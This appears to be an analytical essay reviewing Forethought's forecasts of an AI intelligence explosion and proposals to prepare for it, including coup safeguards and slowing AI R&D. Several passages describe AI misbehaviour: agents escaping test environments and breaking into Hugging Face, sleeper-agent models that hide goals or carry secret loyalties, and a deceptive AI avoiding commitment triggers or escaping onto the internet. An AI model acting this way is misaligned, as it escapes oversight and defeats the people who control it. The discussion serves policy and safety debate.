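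Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software progress could plausibly accelerate even with a fixed supply of hardware. Whether it does depends on how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson began with an estimate of 1.4 from image-recognition software. He raised it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and developers keep improving models after the main training run. He then lowered it to 1.2 because hardware would no longer be growing and ideas would get harder to find.

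Davidson spreads his probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives about a 58 per cent chance of a value above 1, close to the "roughly even chance" in the March paper. Small changes to his adjustments would make a value below 1 more likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute bottlenecks cut the returns to about a third, and so below 1. It proposes testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

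MacAskill's forecast is fairly moderate. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of AI progress will happen in one year. He gives much larger software explosions a 10 to 20 per cent chance and says he could change his mind completely. These figures are close to those in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which gives about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A critic on LessWrong complained that the paper did not stress enough how crude its estimates were.

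All these figures describe progress in AI rather than in technology generally, so MacAskill can hold a moderate view of the software loop and still expect a century of technological progress in a decade.

In some models of the loop, AI capabilities rise towards infinity by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, argues that this is harder to achieve than the usual equations imply, because each round of improvement takes time. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number fit, however large each improvement is. Progress could still be dangerously fast, since even AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would produce a decade of AI progress every year.

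Colbourn thought that human-level AI would come sooner than the paper assumed. A footnote in the paper uses GPT-6 as an example of a model that might match a human. Training it would take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses in learning up to adulthood, which leaves a lot of room for better algorithms. Colbourn asked why GPT-5 would not be enough, and wrote that there would then be room for a ten billion-fold improvement.

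Colbourn appears to have the direction of the change wrong. GPT-5 would take about a hundredth of the computation of GPT-6, so if it matched a human, the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people would shrink to about 1,000-fold. The acceleration would start sooner but have less room to continue before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Moorhouse replied that he did not expect GPT-5 to be able to replace a human researcher. Colbourn disagreed, but by "GPT-5" he meant a model as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3, with reasoning and tools added, and not necessarily the product OpenAI would sell under that name.

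### When will AI match human researchers?

Colbourn and Moorhouse were arguing about when AI will reach human parity, and some sceptics also dispute the forecast on this point. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a paper by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, who mostly model AI that cannot replace human researchers. If AI never can, the forecast century of progress in a decade will not begin. Forethought has become somewhat more cautious about when parity will arrive. One version of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" called it "fairly likely" within the coming years, while the revised web version says the coming decade or two.

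Part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence for parity was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of machine-learning tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, had been doubling about every seven months. They extrapolated that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years, between 2028 and 2031.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that this important claim rested on a paper METR had not yet released. One of METR's researchers answered that the trend went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the doubling time had fallen to three or four months since 2024. Only six models showed the faster pace, so it was unclear which trend would continue. In the study, which METR published later in March 2025, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

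A working month is about 167 hours, so going from hour-long to month-long tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. If task length doubles every three and a half months, AI would reach month-long tasks around May 2027, about ten months before the earliest date in the March paper. If it doubles every seven months, AI would reach them in the middle of 2029, well inside the paper's range, so the paper's estimate did not depend on the faster trend.

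We can't tell from either date when AI will reach human parity. A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that AI could complete tasks of any length like METR's and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

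Ordinary productivity growth before parity would not refute the forecast. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it equals only 4 per cent of human effort a year before parity and less than 0.2 per cent two years before. Its effect would barely show in national statistics, even if MacAskill and Moorhouse were right. A better early test is whether laboratories can keep up as AI takes over the planning and analysis of experiments. If untested hypotheses pile up even after laboratories expand and automate, physical research is probably a tighter limit than the March paper allows.

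## Can anyone usefully prepare now?

Even if the forecast is right and humans stay in control of AI, preparing now could be a waste of effort if an aligned superintelligence could quickly redo the work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of the challenges they discuss. They expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping people's preferences to come late, so they see little value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few people who understand them.

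### What cannot wait

Some challenges arrive before any AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. AI could also damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help regulate it.

Other problems have to be

 influenced before they arise, because the chance to do so comes early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many countries later build drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, even when negotiators have very capable advisers. Presidents and chief executives also usually serve for years,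 so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already have the job.

Setting precedents early is risky because a bad rule can last sixty years as easily as a good one, and the people writing it now know less than their successors will. A temporary ban on sending space-settling probes beyond the Solar System avoids this problem because it lets better-informed people decide how to divide the stars.

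A superintelligent adviser also helps only if people take its advice. Politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and may choose AI the same way. Developers could build an adviser that flatters its users or one that challenges them, and could offer it to everyone or to a handful of officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting good advice to the right people even a few months sooner could be enormously useful. I think this is their best answer to the objection, because anyone who plans to leave everything to superintelligence should care who can consult it.

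### The 20 per cent bargain

The best-known example in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" of an opportunity that won't last is a power-sharing deal between the United States and China. The choice is between a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The deal would also require whichever country won to respect the other's sovereignty.

A guaranteed fifth of the power and a 20 per cent chance of having all of it give the same share on average, so any preference for the guarantee comes from risk aversion. One simple way to represent risk aversion is to value each share of power at its square root. If having all the power is worth 1, the guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning would then settle for as little as 4 per cent of the power, and its rival, with an 80 per cent chance,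 would settle for 64 per cent. That leaves 32 per cent to bargain over. A country that cared only about its average share would have no reason to prefer the deal, and one that mainly wanted to come out on top would rather gamble.

The deal can still work if the two countries disagree somewhat about the odds. If the weaker country put its own chance at 40 per cent while the stronger still put its own at 80, they would need shares of 16 and 64 per cent, which add up to less than the whole. Without risk aversion, they would need 40 and 80 per cent, a total of 120 per cent.

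Lopsided odds are a bigger problem, because a government confident of winning has much less to insure against. In an even race each side would accept 25 per cent of the total, leaving half to bargain over, but at odds of 95 to 5 less than a tenth is left. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has carried a similar argument about racing itself, which is that if both countries fear permanent domination, they should be less willing to race the more evenly matched they seem.

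Even a deal that both sides want needs enforcement, because the winner gains nothing by sharing afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help. For example, two countries might build automated armies that verifiably cannot break a treaty. But that technology might not exist until one side is clearly ahead and no longer wants to sign.

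The domestic version looks easier, because nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no one person should be able to seize the government, and the country already has courts and a legislature to enforce rules against it. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* strongly agreed with the whole passage and urged governments to move quickly on "No duh" agreements that would make later wrongdoing harder. The same commenter supported requiring international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System, to avoid centuries of worry about a robot colony five solar systems away. This was one reader on a sympathetic forum, so the comment is weak evidence of how governments would respond.

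### Who would do what?

The paper's list of actions is uneven. Some name a person or institution that could start soon, while others mostly name a goal.

| Proposal | Who would act | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Let civil servants use the best AI | US and UK governments | Revise or waive restrictive rules, agree confidentiality terms with AI companies, train staff |
| Settle how AI should act in a constitutional crisis | AI companies | Write down what a model does if a president's order may be unconstitutional |
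| Use researchers' bargaining power | Machine-learning researchers | Form a bloc that refuses to work for anyone who crosses agreed red lines |
| Limit missions beyond the Solar System | Countries negotiating a space treaty | Add a clause requiring broad international consent |
| Agree when an intelligence explosion has begun | Unspecified | Pick a trigger, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work |
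| Protect digital minds | Unspecified | Research which rights would be desirable |
| Empower responsible leaders | Voters, investors, consumers, journalists | Favour the more responsible politicians and companies |

The researchers' bloc has to act before AI can do its members' jobs, because they lose their influence after that. The last proposal names many people but gives investors no way to tell a responsible AI company from one that merely sounds responsible. Starting with research on digital minds makes sense because the obvious rules can go badly wrong. For example, giving every AI instance a vote would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

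Other groups have written more specific lists. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. This is a much smaller step than an agreement to divide up the future, but it might produce some of the verification methods that such an agreement would need.

### Measures that could backfire

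MacAskill and Moorhouse also want helpful superintelligence to arrive earlier, so that it can assist with the other challenges. Colbourn objected that this would raise the risk of takeover, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Moorhouse answered that he had stressed "helpful" and did not favour speeding up the most advanced AI in general. Colbourn replied that nobody can ensure that superintelligence will be helpful, and that AI developers may take the proposal as permission to go faster. Most of his objection applies to training a stronger model to get better forecasts, but not to building a better forecasting tool from an existing model.

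They also disagreed about "if-then" commitments, in which governments or companies agree now to act once a particular event occurs. Colbourn thought that by the time anyone confirms the event, it may be too late to respond, for instance if an early superintelligence has already escaped onto the internet. Moorhouse agreed that a simple version could fail this way, especially if a deceptive AI system deliberately avoided setting off the trigger. But he said most of the commitments he had in mind were not about takeover, and he doubted they would be harder to establish than a blanket moratorium.

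One of the paper's examples is a set of limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The space economy would then need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's. Diplomats would have more than six years to act if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month, in which case they should have set the trigger much lower. This kind of commitment can work when the activity that triggers it is hard to hide and grows slowly enough, so it suits mining better than an AI system that may be concealing its abilities.

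### Pausing, pacing or speeding up

Colbourn complained that the paper never mentions a pause or a moratorium. It does discuss slowing the intelligence explosion, for example through mandatory safety tests or by giving one country a large enough lead that it can proceed cautiously. Moorhouse said that he and Colbourn probably disagreed about how productive and feasible a pause would be, but conceded that the paper perhaps should have emphasized that option more.

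"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also suggests slowing the explosion by starting it earlier. Better algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the fastest period would be less extreme. Colbourn called this reckless, because nobody knows at what point AI will start to accelerate its own development. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it set off an explosion by accident, and said that developers should measure and report how much AI is speeding up their research.

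In his LessWrong reply to Bensinger, wdmacaskill described himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether to speed up or slow down AI development at present. He leaned towards thinking speeding up was mildly good, partly because society would wake up to AI sooner and have more time to invest in alignment. He also argued that it would have been good if researchers had found human-level algorithms at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, because progress would then have had to wait for chips, which take longer to build and are easier to control than software.

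This argument applies only before AI does much of the research. Going faster after that point makes the explosion steeper rather than flatter, so MacAskill's own reasoning then favours slowing down.

By autumn 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were calling for slower AI development. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) took the safety case for slowing as given and asked whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Under the proposal, companies would do frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power they use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

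Parrack argues that the US can do this without falling behind because its main advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Because adding chips brings diminishing returns, that might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, but it could still give up some speed and keep pace. If China spent half its computing power on research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for running AI (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Accidents also cause delays, and OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

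Others disagreed about what a slowdown would do to the race. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) was more favourable, but argued that Washington would also need to secure matching restraint from Beijing. Parrack's figures are a reasonable answer to Leavy as long as China cannot copy American models. Parrack concedes that China might be able to, and that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. The case for pacing therefore depends on companies using the extra time to improve their security.

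None of this would satisfy Colbourn, since companies would keep building stronger models, only more slowly. The nine-to-one figure is also a problem for the power-sharing bargain. Although it is not a forecast of who will win, a government that believed it had so large an advantage would see less reason to share power.

### AI-enabled coups as a test case

A month after the March paper, Forethought published a much more detailed plan for one of its challenges. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They identified three risk factors:

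- **Singular loyalty.** A dictator today needs soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them could obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which might eventually run military robots. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
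- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

The third factor matters because one company could run so many AI systems. The largest AI company might have 10^23 operations a second of computing power by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. A plotter might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

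The proposed safeguards are more specific than most of those in the March paper. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models and training data for secret loyalties, and build security that holds even against their own senior executives. They should also share powerful AI with several independent groups. Governments should write these measures into contracts and law, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person controls enough military AI to stage a coup.

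One difficulty is that the people who would have to adopt these rules include those the rules are meant to restrain. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules. They reply that one person could not remove some safeguards, such as limits built into the software, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. They also think that powerful people who do not yet know who would benefit have good reason to support restrictions on everyone. This is the same reasoning as in the 20 per cent bargain, but here more institutions already exist to enforce the agreement.

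Davidson and colleagues called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected" when they announced the work on the EA Forum. The ranking is hard to check because they make no claim about how many people would try to seize power in this way. They add in a footnote that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, the risk would still be worth working on because it is neglected.

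A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* used the footnote to argue that preventing coups could do harm. The commenter assumed that a coup destroys a tenth of the future's value, that AI takeover destroys nearly all of it, and that a coup ends the race that makes AI takeover likely. A coup would then be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10 per cent.

One reply was that successful coups would mostly happen in worlds where alignment was going well. Plotters would have to trust their AI, because most people would oppose them and could not help supervise it. If the AI seized a country and then handed it over as instructed, it was probably aligned anyway. As an illustration, the chance of AI takeover might be 20 per cent overall but only 5 per cent in worlds where a coup would succeed. The coup would then sacrifice a tenth of the future's value to avoid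 an expected loss of a twentieth. The commenter doubted that a successful coup would be such strong evidence of alignment, since a misaligned system might keep a human figurehead for as long as one was useful.

The participants ended up closer on policy, agreeing that people must consider how each safeguard affects the risk of AI takeover. Checking models for hidden loyalties should help with both dangers. The benefit of sharing powerful AI more widely is less clear, because sharing makes a monopoly harder but could also give a misaligned system more places to escape from.

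Other commenters worried that a president who feared a coup might respond to the warning by installing allies at AI companies or racing harder against China. Another pointed out that hackers could take over a trusted project from outside. Otto, a commenter on the EA Forum, supported the safeguards but thought they might be insufficient. He noted that even without a coup, everyone outside the leading country would have no say. He agreed with the authors that the public might find coups an easier reason to slow AI down than misalignment.

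### Is any of it working?

In a LessWrong comment, apparently about "Better Futures", MacAskill (posting as wdmacaskill) called this kind of work exploratory and said that "tractability is still unclear". In an essay in Forethought's newsletter, he argues that AI safety and protection against engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, until concerted effort made them tractable. A reader asked whether anyone was safer as a result. Researchers can make progress without making anyone safer if the danger grows faster.

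An EA Forum comment on *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* went further, arguing that most interventions would help in some futures and do harm in others, and that nobody knows the odds. This objection is a serious problem for a permanent charter of digital rights, but much less so for letting civil servants use better software, because they can stop using it if it goes badly.

Some public policy has moved in a direction similar to Forethought's proposals. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving early access to them. It also reported that Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Neither example shows that Forethought's proposals had any influence, because many people outside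 Forethought have also asked for testing and the option to pause.

There is no direct evidence that a government or company has adopted one of Forethought's proposals. The posts listed in its newsletter from mid-October to 18 November 2026 include new work on power concentration, military AI command and access to space, but Forethought does not announce an adoption in any of them.
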